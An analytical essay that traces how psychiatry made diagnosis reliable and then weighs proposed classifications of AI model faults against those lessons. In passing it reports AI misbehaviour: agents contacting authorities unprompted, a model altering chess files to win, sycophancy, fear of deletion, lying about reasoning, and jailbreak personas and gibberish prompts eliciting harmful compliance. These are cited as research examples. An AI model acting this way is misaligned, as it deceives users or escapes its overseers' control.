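Suppose two psychiatrists each sort 20 patients into three diagnoses, and each uses the three equally often. The probability that both choose a given diagnosis by chance is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the probability that they agree by chance on any of the three is 3/9, or one third. If they agree on 16 of the 20 patients, the observed agreement is 0.80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70. They reached 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

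Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare conditions. Suppose two doctors each diagnose a rare disorder in 5 of 100 patients, but only two of those patients are the same. They agree on 94 patients, including 92 whom neither diagnosed. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. Researchers have mostly replaced percentage agreement with kappa and similar measures for this reason, as *Kappa and base rates* explains. Because kappa depends on how common a disorder is, the same criteria can produce different kappas in different clinics.

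Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa to reassess earlier studies of diagnosis. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974), they argued that reliability limits validity, by which they meant a system's usefulness for its purposes. If two psychiatrists give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one will be a poor guide to the patient's future or treatment. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however, since psychiatrists could agree perfectly on a category that predicts nothing.

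### Writing down the criteria

The group in St. Louis had already begun working to improve agreement between psychiatrists on diagnoses. In 1972, the trainee psychiatrist John Feighner and five colleagues, including Robins and Samuel Guze, published explicit criteria for 14 disorders. For a definite diagnosis of depression, a patient needed a low mood and at least five of eight listed symptoms, such as poor appetite, trouble sleeping and thoughts of suicide. A psychiatrist using these criteria could not diagnose depression from a general impression, and a colleague who disagreed could point to the symptom in dispute.

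Some of the criteria came from evidence. The group dropped constipation from an older list of depressive symptoms because most constipated people are not depressed. They left the amount and frequency of drinking out of the criteria for alcoholism after a follow-up study showed that these were hard to establish and did not change who received the diagnosis. Other choices were closer to guesses. Walter Cassidy, whose 1957 study provided the model for the depression criteria, had required six of ten symptoms. When someone later asked him why, he answered, "It sounded about right." In his suicide research, Robins had introduced the diagnosis "undiagnosed" so that nobody had to force a poorly documented case into a category.

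Spitzer visited St. Louis about six times in the early 1970s while developing criteria for a large study of depression. He then persuaded the committee for the third edition of the DSM to use explicit criteria throughout. DSM-III appeared in 1980 with far more disorders than the Feighner group had described. It left out theories about causes so that psychoanalysts and biological psychiatrists could use the same definitions.

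In the field trial for DSM-III, the overall kappa for the main mental disorders was 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. The trial had serious weaknesses, although this result looked like a great success. The clinicians chose which patients to include, and the organisers trusted them not to discuss the cases. Many diagnoses had very few patients, and four had a perfect kappa of 1.00 based on three cases or fewer each.

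### What makes a diagnosis valid

Robins and Guze had described how to test whether a category was worth agreeing on in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970). Their method has five phases:

1. Describe the clinical picture.
2. Look for laboratory findings.
3. Separate the disorder from others with similar symptoms.
4. Follow the patients to see whether they have the same outcome.
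5. Check whether the disorder runs in families.

Robins and Guze applied this approach to schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered while others did not. Follow-up and family studies separated the two groups, and Robins and Guze concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Symptoms at the first interview could suggest this conclusion but not establish it.

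*The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) emphasises that the five phases form a loop. If a follow-up study shows that patients with the same diagnosis have different outcomes, researchers revise the description. But the people who wrote DSM-III did not apply the method systematically. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that they knew validity mattered but lacked evidence for it, and hoped that reliable categories would allow later researchers to supply that evidence.

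*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* compares the five phases with later research, which supplied less than hoped. No laboratory abnormality is specific to any one psychiatric disorder. Patients' diagnoses change over time, for instance from depression to bipolar disorder, and members of one family may have a wide variety of disorders.

Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. Suppose one definition of schizophrenia selects patients with more affected relatives, while another selects patients with worse outcomes. Kenneth Kendler, who expanded the five phases into a longer list of "validators" in 1980, later acknowledged that evidence alone cannot settle which definition to use. Someone has to decide whether heredity or outcome matters more, and that may depend on whether the definition is for a geneticist or a doctor planning treatment.

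### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested selected diagnoses at 11 academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes a stronger design than the one used for the 1980 edition. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions without knowing the earlier diagnoses. The clinicians used their ordinary methods, and patients with several disorders could take part.

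| Disorder | Kappa, all sites | Range across sites | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 | very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 | good |
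| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site | good |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site | questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 | unacceptable |

The result for major depression is striking because the disorder is among the most common psychiatric diagnoses. Clinicians at these sites diagnosed it in roughly 30% of patients. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means the second clinician confirmed only about half of the first clinician's diagnoses. The criteria had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the low agreement.

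The researchers attribute the disagreement between clinicians partly to patients who had several conditions at once. At the Houston site, many patients had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. If one clinician recorded all four disorders and another thought that post-traumatic stress explained all the symptoms, they would agree on post-traumatic stress and disagree on the rest. The Houston figures fit this explanation, with a kappa of 0.69 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.25 for depression.

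Reliability also varied between sites. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic agreed well on bipolar disorder (kappa 0.73), while those in San Antonio agreed poorly (0.27) using the same criteria. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis, had a kappa of 0.49 at a site where most patients were in hospital, but only 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites with mainly outpatients. Reliability therefore depends on the patients and the setting as well as the criteria, so a good result from one specialist clinic may not apply elsewhere.

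Psychiatrists argued about how to judge these numbers before anyone had seen them. By a widely used standard from Fleiss, a kappa below 0.4 was poor. In January 2012, Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed that 0.2 to 0.4 should be acceptable, since doctors in other fields often agree no better. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that researchers in one of the medical studies cited as a comparison had called their own kappas of about 0.4 "poor". Spitzer and his colleagues thought anything below 0.6 should cause concern, because DSM-III had done better. The reply was that the DSM-III trial's methods had probably inflated its results.

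The 2013 figures are more credible than the 1980 ones, so the drop does not prove that diagnosis had become worse. But a better trial does not make a kappa of 0.28 adequate for choosing a patient's treatment. Lowering the standard shortly before the results appeared also made it harder to tell whether a diagnosis had failed.

### What the categories cost

Explicit criteria gave researchers a common language, but they also made overlapping diagnoses more visible. Under DSM-III's original strict hierarchy, a severe disorder such as schizophrenia ruled out a separate diagnosis of, for example, an anxiety disorder. A large population survey showed that this rule discarded useful information, so later editions removed many of the exclusions. Patients then received more diagnoses. In Houston, most people with depression, post-traumatic stress, alcohol problems or generalised anxiety had more than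 one of these conditions. Someone with three diagnoses may have three disorders or a single disorder that the manual splits up.

Patients with the same diagnosis can also have little in common. The current definition of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations, and two patients can qualify while sharing only one symptom. A drug that helps one may do nothing for the other. *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology found large biological differences among patients with the same psychiatric diagnosis.

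Doctors and patients may also come to treat a label as a thing that causes the symptoms. Saying that a man can't sleep because he has depression explains little if his sleeplessness is part of the reason for the diagnosis. Some researchers think the symptoms may have no single underlying cause. On their "network" view, sleeplessness causes tiredness, tiredness makes work harder, and failure at work lowers mood, which disturbs sleep again. Kraepelin's contemporary Karl Jaspers had already treated many diagnoses as ideal types, meaning patterns that a doctor compares a patient to, rather than as separate diseases.

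Diagnostic categories also have commercial value. *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* notes that a 1962 American law required prescription drugs to target specific diseases. A drug company therefore benefits when a manual recognises a condition that its product might treat. Experts who write about diagnosis often work with such companies. Of the three people who wrote the 2012 letter on reliability, Spitzer reported no financial ties, Janet Williams worked for a pharmaceutical services company, and Jean Endicott had received research money from drug makers or advised them. These ties do not show bias, and the three argued for stricter standards, but they illustrate how hard it can be to find experts without links to the industry.

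Better agreement among clinicians could not have settled whether homosexuality was a disorder. The 1968 edition of the DSM listed it as one, and clinicians could probably have agreed very well on who fitted the description. From 1970, gay activists protested at the association's meetings. They could cite the psychologist Evelyn Hooker, who had reported in 1957 that expert judges could not tell gay men from straight men by their results on personality tests. Spitzer, who worked on the question for the association, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. The trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the DSM in December 1973, and 58% of the members who voted in a referendum the next year supported them. The association kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their homosexuality until 1987.

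Whether a condition counts as a disorder depends partly on a judgement about harm, which no laboratory finding can supply. Opponents complained that psychiatrists were settling a scientific question by ballot, but the older classification had also contained such a judgement, which the psychiatrists who wrote it had not had to defend in public.

### Mechanisms and dimensions as alternatives

Dissatisfaction with the DSM led the National Institute of Mental Health, the main American funder of psychiatric research, to start the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project in 2009. RDoC organises research in a grid. One side lists broad systems of the mind, such as those that respond to threat, process rewards or control attention. The other lists levels at which scientists can study them, from genes and cells to brain circuits and people's own reports. A researcher interested in fear might study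 people with several diagnoses, along with healthy people, and look for a mechanism they share.

This approach avoids the assumption that the DSM's categories correspond to separate mechanisms. It has influenced how researchers design studies, but it has not produced a replacement manual for clinicians. Critics also object that it locates disorder in individuals and neglects their social circumstances. According to Kuntz, the 2026 task force thinks that progress with biological markers depends less on finding new signals than on shared definitions, standards of analysis and independent validation. Psychiatrists needed much the same things in the 1970s, when they were trying to agree on symptoms.

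In 2017, researchers proposed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which is still based on symptoms but replaces sharp categories with dimensions. They use statistics to find which symptoms tend to occur together and arrange them in levels, and a patient receives a score on each dimension. Worry and low mood, for example, contribute to narrower dimensions of anxiety and depression, which both belong to a broad "internalising" dimension. A person who is both anxious and depressed therefore no longer appears to have two unrelated illnesses.

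Dimensions fit much of the evidence on overlap better than categories do. But doctors still have to decide whether to prescribe a drug, and insurers whether to pay for it, so somebody must choose a cut-off. Symptoms that occur together may also have different causes. Clinicians and researchers have begun to use HiTOP's measures, but HiTOP has not replaced the DSM in ordinary practice. The DSM-5 field trials also included ratings of 13 kinds of symptoms that occur across diagnoses.

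The American Psychiatric Association is now planning the next edition of its diagnostic manual. *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (Sears, 2026), published on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, describes an editorial about the manual. The editorial argues that neither more categories nor biological markers will solve the manual's deeper problems, and calls for more attention to personal experience, relationships and social context.

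### Lessons for a new classification

Anyone classifying the faults of AI models could begin with a few categories, written criteria and the option of "undiagnosed". They should decide what level of agreement is acceptable before testing the criteria. Examiners who did not write the criteria should then apply them independently to ordinary, unselected cases, and the results should include a kappa and the number of cases for each category. Good agreement would justify checking whether cases with the same diagnosis share a cause or respond to the same correction.

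In psychiatry, two examiners can disagree because the patient changed between interviews. Examiners of an AI model could each interview an identical copy, which would remove this source of disagreement. Researchers could also revise a category as soon as results from replays or retraining contradicted it, without waiting years for follow-up studies. They would still need a standard for judging which behaviours are harmful, because examiners can agree on a diagnosis and know its cause without establishing that the behaviour does harm.

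## The classifications proposed for model disorders

A model-behaviour clinician could already use several classifications. Some borrow the form of a psychiatric manual, while others come from people who catalogue accidents involving AI. None has been tested in anything like the DSM-5 field trials, but two small studies have measured how often raters agree.

### Thirty-two disorders grouped by behaviour

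*Psychopathia Machinalis* classifies faults by what a system does, whatever the technical cause. Watson and Hessami started with well-known failures, such as invented facts and reward gaming, and added reports of strange behaviour published by laboratories, journalists, blogs and forums. They then sorted the recurring patterns into seven groups, which they call axes.

| Axis | Disorders | What goes wrong | Example | Presumed risk |
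|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 5 | handling of information | inventing plausible facts | low to moderate |
| Cognitive | 7 | reasoning | repeating the same useless steps | low to high |
| Alignment | 2 | following human intentions | putting a user's comfort before accuracy | low |
| Ontological | 7 | the system's account of itself | claiming to have had a childhood | low to moderate |
| Tool and interface | 2 | turning decisions into actions | losing the context when using a tool | moderate |
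| Memetic | 3 | resistance to harmful ideas | building up a delusion together with a user | high to critical |
| Revaluation | 6 | values | gradually reinterpreting its goals | moderate to critical |

Each disorder has an English and a Latin name. The one commonly known as hallucination, for example, is called Synthetic Confabulation, or *Confabulatio Simulata*. Watson and Hessami list the systems prone to each disorder, the presumed causes in training and the likely course without treatment. They also adapt several human therapies. Their version of cognitive behavioural therapy involves finding contradictions in a model's written reasoning and retraining the model on corrected reasoning.

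People outside the company can use a classification like this because it requires a transcript rather than the weights. But it can divide one system's behaviour among many disorders. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney in early 2023, is the published example for eight of the 32 disorders. A single *New York Times* article about one conversation with it illustrates three disorders on three different axes. Sydney may have had three separate faults or only one. To find out, researchers would need to identify models with one of these faults but not the others, or show that each fault needs a different correction.

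Some entries describe disorders of systems that do not exist yet. Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI discards human values as obsolete, supposedly affects self-improving superintelligence. The published example is an agent that was researching taxes, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities, and tried to do so through outdated software. Watson and Hessami describe a similar case in their pilot study, in which Claude Opus drafted emails to regulators about a fictitious fraud in a drug trial. They offered three diagnoses for that case, none of which was Übermenschal Ascendancy.

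### Five categories meant to follow the cause

Grouping faults by behaviour can put together faults that need different corrections. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of two models that invent facts, one because its training data contain errors and the other because its system prompt pressures it to answer. Jeong therefore sorts faults by the layer where the cause lies, calling the weights the "Core" and the instructions and surroundings the "Shell".

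The five categories cover 20 cases, one of which belongs to two categories. The first category's name refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's ratings.

| Category | Cases | Stated mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Performance Artifacts | 7 | training rewards seeming competent and agreeable | never asking what an ambiguous instruction means |
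| Shell-Core Override Pathology | 4 | instructions override the model's default behaviour | a competitive prompt that ends cooperation |
| Context and Memory Conditions | 2 | the model misjudges what it knows or remembers | staying confident while losing track of the facts |
| Core Identity and Plasticity | 3 | the weights determine how strongly the model reacts to changes | behaving differently in English and Korean |
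| Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions | 5 | no single mechanism | altering a chess program's files in order to win |

The layer is supposed to determine the treatment. "Shell Therapy" changes the prompt or the environment, and "Core Therapy" retrains the model. Jeong considers Shell Therapy alone "palliative at best" for a fault in the weights. OpenAI's instruction to stop mentioning goblins would be only palliative.

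Jeong proposes a mechanism for a disorder in only three of the categories. Jeong treats variation in Core Identity and Plasticity as a guide to how a model will respond to other changes, not as pathological in itself. The last category is mixed and includes lessons about measurement, such as that a model can look healthy or ill depending on how the analyst counts its behaviour.

### Classifications without clinical terms

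The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, uses a classification with no medical vocabulary. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, propose labelling each incident with the system's goal, the methods its developers used and the technical causes of the failure. News reports nearly always reveal the goal but seldom the cause, so an annotator works from one to the other:

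1. Label the goal, such as translation, from the reports.
2. Find earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely method.
4. Find earlier incidents that share the method.
5. Infer the likely causes of the failure.

The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential", and an incident had 3.8 failure causes on average. The "potential" label lets annotators acknowledge how little outsiders know. However, an early mistake can spread when later annotators consult the old labels, and a cause may then look more common than it is.

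Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. The scheme doesn't apply when a system causes harm without a technical failure, as when someone uses a working image generator to make a deepfake. Paeth and colleagues also doubt that better access would always reveal the cause, because even the developers may have lost the relevant logs or never recorded them.

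The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker's causal taxonomy covers the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. Its domain taxonomy divides seven broad kinds of risk, such as discrimination and malicious use, into 24 subdomains. "Causal" means much less here than in medicine, because a label can record that a harm was unintentional but not which part of the training or software produced it.

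### One mistranslation under four classifications

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Pittaras and McGregor use this incident as their worked example, and Watson and Hessami include it in their pilot study. The M-CARE and MIT rows below show the result of applying each scheme's published rules to the case.

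| Classification | Label | What to expect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | probably Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection, or seeing false patterns | moderate risk, worse if something reinforces the habit | find contradictions in the written reasoning and retrain on corrected reasoning |
| M-CARE | a fault in the Core, but no category that clearly fits | no specific prediction | better training data or retraining |
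| Goals, methods and failures | translation; neural network and distributional learning; distributional bias and limited training data | similar errors in other translators that have few examples of a dialect | none stated, but the causes suggest collecting more examples |
| MIT's causal and domain taxonomies | unintentional harm after deployment, probably from a lack of capability or robustness | no prediction for this system, but a count of similar incidents | none stated |

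Watson and Hessami do not publish a correct answer, but their description mentions "an apophenic causal leap", and apophenia is the habit of seeing patterns that are not there. The diagnosis does not help much, because Facebook's translator was a neural network that produced no written reasoning to check for contradictions. Watson and Hessami's definition of a disorder also excludes isolated errors, so a single mistranslation would not count unless the translator regularly made the same kind of mistake.

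The label "limited training data" is more useful because it names a cause that an engineer can test. If the translator makes fewer such mistakes after training on more examples of the dialect, that cause is probably right. Pittaras and McGregor inferred the cause partly from a news report about how many Arabic dialects there are, so it was still a hypothesis.

The closest published comparison for MIT's taxonomy is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 362*, in which Facebook's moderation software flagged gardeners' discussions of hoes. The tracker lists that error under lack of capability or robustness. A rater might instead file the 2017 translation incident under discrimination if they thought it mattered more that the translator served Arabic speakers badly. MIT suggests that future raters could score the relevance of every category rather than choose one.

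The clinical classifications fit a chatbot better. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and abandon correct answers under slight pressure. Jeong classifies this as an RLHF Performance Artifact. In *Psychopathia Machinalis* it would be Parasitic Hyperempathy, which supposedly develops when training rewards niceness too much and improves when the rewards are better balanced. Both diagnoses suggest changing the reward, though an engineer who already knew the cause would need neither.

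Grouping by behaviour may separate related disorders in this case. If the flattered user has a delusion, the same agreeableness is classified as Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome, which is on a different axis and has a high rather than a low presumed risk. The difference in risk is real, but Watson and Hessami trace that syndrome partly to a bias towards agreeing with users, so the two disorders may share a cause and a correction. Jeong's approach would keep them together, provided that the supposed cause is correct.

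### How often raters agree

Watson and Hessami invited colleagues to test their classification, and 12 took part. Three described themselves as novices with AI systems, six as adept and three as experts. They read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three disorders for each. On average, 83.8% of the raters (about ten of the 12) chose the most common answer.

If the raters had chosen among the three answers at random, the most common answer would have received 5.73 of the twelve votes on average, or 48%. This is higher than one third because random votes usually split unevenly, and any uneven split gives at least one answer more than four votes. The raters did much better than 48%.

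However, two clinicians would agree less than 83.8% of the time. If 10 of the 12 raters choose the same answer, two raters picked at random agree about 70% of the time.

Watson and Hessami report a kappa of 0.70 for one pair of the three experts and give no figure for the other two pairs. As with the two psychiatrists and their 20 patients, this could mean that the pair agreed on 16 of the 20 vignettes, and two more disagreements would have reduced the kappa to 0.55.

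The vignettes are a bigger problem than the number of raters. At least five contain the answer:

- A vignette about Google's LaMDA describes the model as "expressing fear of deletion". One of the answers is "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted".
- Another quotes researchers as concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and an answer uses the same words.
- A trick for evading ChatGPT's safeguards produces a "malicious twin persona", which matches an answer about a malicious "evil twin".
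- Bing's chatbot shows "a fragmented sense of self", and an answer mentions a "fragmented sense of identity".
- A faulty sorting routine written by the AI system AlphaDev supposedly reveals "internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals". The matching answer is about conflicting subagents, and the vignette gives no evidence that any existed.

Agreement on these vignettes mainly shows that the raters read them carefully.

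Three other vignettes do not describe a disorder under Watson and Hessami's definition. Two describe simple bugs, which the definition excludes. In March 2023, a caching error in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Watson and Hessami themselves list the disorder it is meant to illustrate as an "implementation bug" in their table of causes. In 2012, faulty trading code cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The third vignette describes the unusual behaviour of a human, an engineer who founded a church to worship AI.

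Raters who noticed any of this could not report it, because they had to choose one of the three diagnoses for every vignette. Each diagnosis was described in a few words, so the pilot mainly tested those descriptions rather than the full diagnostic criteria. A harder test would offer all 32 disorders, along with "no disorder" and "undiagnosed", and would use transcripts instead of summaries that already interpret the behaviour.

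MIT's pilot was closer to ordinary work. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the original reports of ten incidents and classified each incident under five taxonomies. For ordered scales, MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. The reviewers rated ten kinds of harm for each incident, so the severity figure comes from 100 ratings, while the legal risk figure comes from only ten.

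These results are lower than Watson and Hessami's kappa of 0.70, but they don't show that clinical labels are more reliable, because MIT's reviewers had to find the relevant facts in the reports and choose from complete scales. Low agreement about severity would also be a problem for a clinical classification. Watson and Hessami count a pattern as a disorder only if it causes significant impairment, and clinicians may disagree about what counts as significant.

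The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating, which MIT used to score eight language models. On harm severity, domain and cause, several models matched the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. This comparison favours the models. If the reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer for two of them, each reviewer matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model needs to match it on only six to equal the agreement between the reviewers.

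Four models agreed with the consensus on the European risk levels less than chance would predict. MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and propose clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies. Clearer criteria probably helped, as they had in psychiatry. But MIT developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. It plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check this.

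### Whether M-CARE's causes are known

A classification by cause can be worse than one by behaviour if the causes are wrong, because people may then try to correct the wrong layer. Jeong has not tested whether other examiners would put the cases in the same categories, and all 20 cases come from a single research group. A more basic question is how Jeong knows which layer is responsible.

The evidence is weakest for the largest category, RLHF Performance Artifacts. Five of its seven entries come from one agent's reports about itself. The agent said, for example, that it had asked no questions about 76 ambiguous instructions, and suggested that its training had penalised displays of uncertainty. Jeong's diagnosis adopts this explanation, but the agent's instructions or accumulated memory could also have discouraged questions.

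To test the explanation, a researcher could give the same ambiguous instructions to a model before and after RLHF, with everything else unchanged. Jeong plans this kind of comparison for another behaviour, cooperation in games, where the results so far show why the cause shouldn't be assumed. Large commercial models cooperated almost all the time, which suggested that RLHF was responsible. Two small models then cooperated in every round, but a third, Llama 3.1 8B, reached mutual cooperation in only 53% of rounds. Jeong now writes that the reasons for the difference "remain unclear".

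The GPT-4o case is better evidence that training can cause such a fault, because the flattery became severe after a particular update. The timing shows that something in the update mattered, but not that human ratings did.

Jeong also reports that the agent's failure to ask questions responded well to treatment. In the ten days after someone added an instruction to ask for clarification, no work had to be redone because of a misunderstanding. This treatment changed the Shell, although the fault was supposed to be in the Core. That does not refute the proposed cause, because an instruction can suppress a habit that comes from training. But the main reason for classifying disorders by layer was to determine the treatment, and in this case the layer did not determine it.

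Only one of the 20 cases rests on a fully controlled experiment. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated about 95% of the time without special instructions and about 20% of the time when Jeong added competitive ones. Nothing else changed, so the instructions caused the difference, although each condition had only ten matches.

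This case has the best evidence for its cause, but it is one of the hardest to call a disorder. Jeong had told one copy to win first and be aggressive, and the other never to lose, so both were arguably doing as they were told.

Jeong acknowledges that four of the conditions found in the self-reporting agent, including its failure to ask questions and its reluctance to abandon pointless tasks, could be parts of one behavioural profile rather than separate conditions. Finding other agents that have only one of the four would help settle this.

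### Models trained to appear depressed or paranoid

Researchers can also study a condition by producing it deliberately, so that they know the cause from the start. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, did this with two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They used another language model to write 1,000 everyday situations for each of two conditions, major depression and paranoid personality disorder, based on the DSM-5's criteria. Each situation came with two healthy responses and two unhealthy ones. In one example, a neighbour looks at the house, and the paranoid response is to close the blinds at once.

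The model was trained only to give the number of an unhealthy response, not to describe feelings. Yet when Milano and Marocco asked the models to complete the sentence "I feel", the most likely word was "grateful" after healthy training and "tired" after depressive training.

They also gave the models questionnaires designed for people and measured the probability the models assigned to answers that indicate illness. To check that the training had not simply damaged the models or made their answers more negative in general, they trained one comparison model on random choices and another on negative choices unrelated to any diagnosis. The table shows the results for Qwen.

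| Training | Probability of depressive answers | Probability of paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The generally negative model is the most informative comparison. Its depression score was almost as high as that of the model trained on depressive choices, so an examiner could not tell the two apart from a high score on that questionnaire alone. The examiner would also need the paranoia score, which was much higher in the generally negative model.

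The experiment shows that narrow training can produce a broad change in behaviour, and that two such changes can be distinct. It also shows that the questionnaires can detect a condition the researchers know is present.

The experiment by Milano and Marocco does not show that depression and paranoia are natural categories of model disorder. They built the training examples from human diagnostic criteria, then tested the models with questionnaires about similar human symptoms. They also trained the two conditions separately, which helps explain why the conditions appeared separate in the results. Someone could use the same method to train a model to hold two unrelated attitudes, and a questionnaire about those attitudes would probably detect them, but this would not show that models are prone to that combination.

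The experiment also does not show how a suspicious or gloomy model would arise in ordinary use. Anthropic's deliberately spoiled version of Opus 4.8 had the same limitation. Milano and Marocco note that no clinicians checked their examples and that nobody has validated the questionnaires for language models. Their scoring method considered only the permitted answers, so a model could not refuse to answer even if it normally would have. They did not examine the models' internal workings.

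Induced conditions could still help test a classification. In an auditing game, examiners could try to assign each model's planted fault to the right category. Researchers could then check whether a correction that works on an induced fault also works on models that developed similar behaviour by accident. Milano and Marocco have not yet tested whether further training would reverse the conditions they induced.

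## Naming model faults after human illnesses

Many proposed names for model disorders come from psychiatry, as does "hallucination", the everyday word for a chatbot's invented facts. In people, a hallucination is a symptom of illness. Critics call such names anthropomorphic because they attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human. Whether a borrowed name helps or misleads depends on how much of its human meaning readers apply to the model.

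### What a borrowed name can claim

Someone who calls a model "desperate" could mean several things. They may only be using the word as a short name for a pattern of behaviour, such as cheating after repeated failure. They may think the human explanation also applies to the model, and so expect it to take risks as a desperate person would and to behave better if something calms it. Or they may mean that the model feels bad.

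A clinician who names a model fault after a human illness needs only a clear definition of the term. If the clinician also uses the illness to explain the fault, they have to compare the explanation's predictions with what the model does. An experiment can support a psychological explanation without showing that the model feels anything, because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

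### The argument from hidden causes

Jeong denies that Model Medicine is anthropomorphic, and calls the likeness between diagnosing patients and diagnosing models "structural isomorphism". A physician can't see a patient's liver, so she notes that the patient looks yellow, asks about tiredness, orders tests, compares the results with known conditions, treats the patient and follows up. An engineer can't directly see why a model invents a fact, and needs similar steps. Medicine has refined these steps for centuries, so Jeong would rather adapt them than start again.

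This is a good argument for borrowing medicine's procedure, but not its names for illnesses, because car mechanics also infer hidden faults from outward signs without calling them diseases. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, since researchers with access to a model's weights can observe far more than a doctor can. They mainly lack the means to interpret what they observe.

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami argue that psychiatric terms give researchers, developers and policymakers a shared vocabulary and could help them anticipate faults that haven't appeared yet. They considered using fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure back to combinations of smaller faults, but preferred psychiatry because it deals with lasting patterns of behaviour that arise from a complex, adaptive system. However, the vocabulary is shared only if people use the terms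 in the same way, and anticipating faults by analogy requires a reason to expect machines to go wrong as people do.

### The persona selection model

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic offered such a reason in February 2026 with their persona selection model. Suppose a story says that Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, a network has to predict what someone with David's ambitions would do. Pretraining on many such texts teaches it to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant's traits largely determine how the model behaves, knowing which traits go together in people should help predict what the model will do in new situations.

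This would explain some otherwise surprising results. Models trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like that sort of person. The effect should disappear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because writing it is no longer a sign of malice. Researchers tried this with essentially the same code, and the models did not become broadly malicious. Other researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

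These experiments are good evidence that human psychology can predict how a fault spreads, but models also fail in ways that people don't. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Some strings of near-gibberish make certain models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the network's limited ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a scientist who gets it wrong. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the network's limitations. On this theory, a fault can lie either in the character or in the network that produces it, and human psychology mainly helps clinicians with faults in the character.

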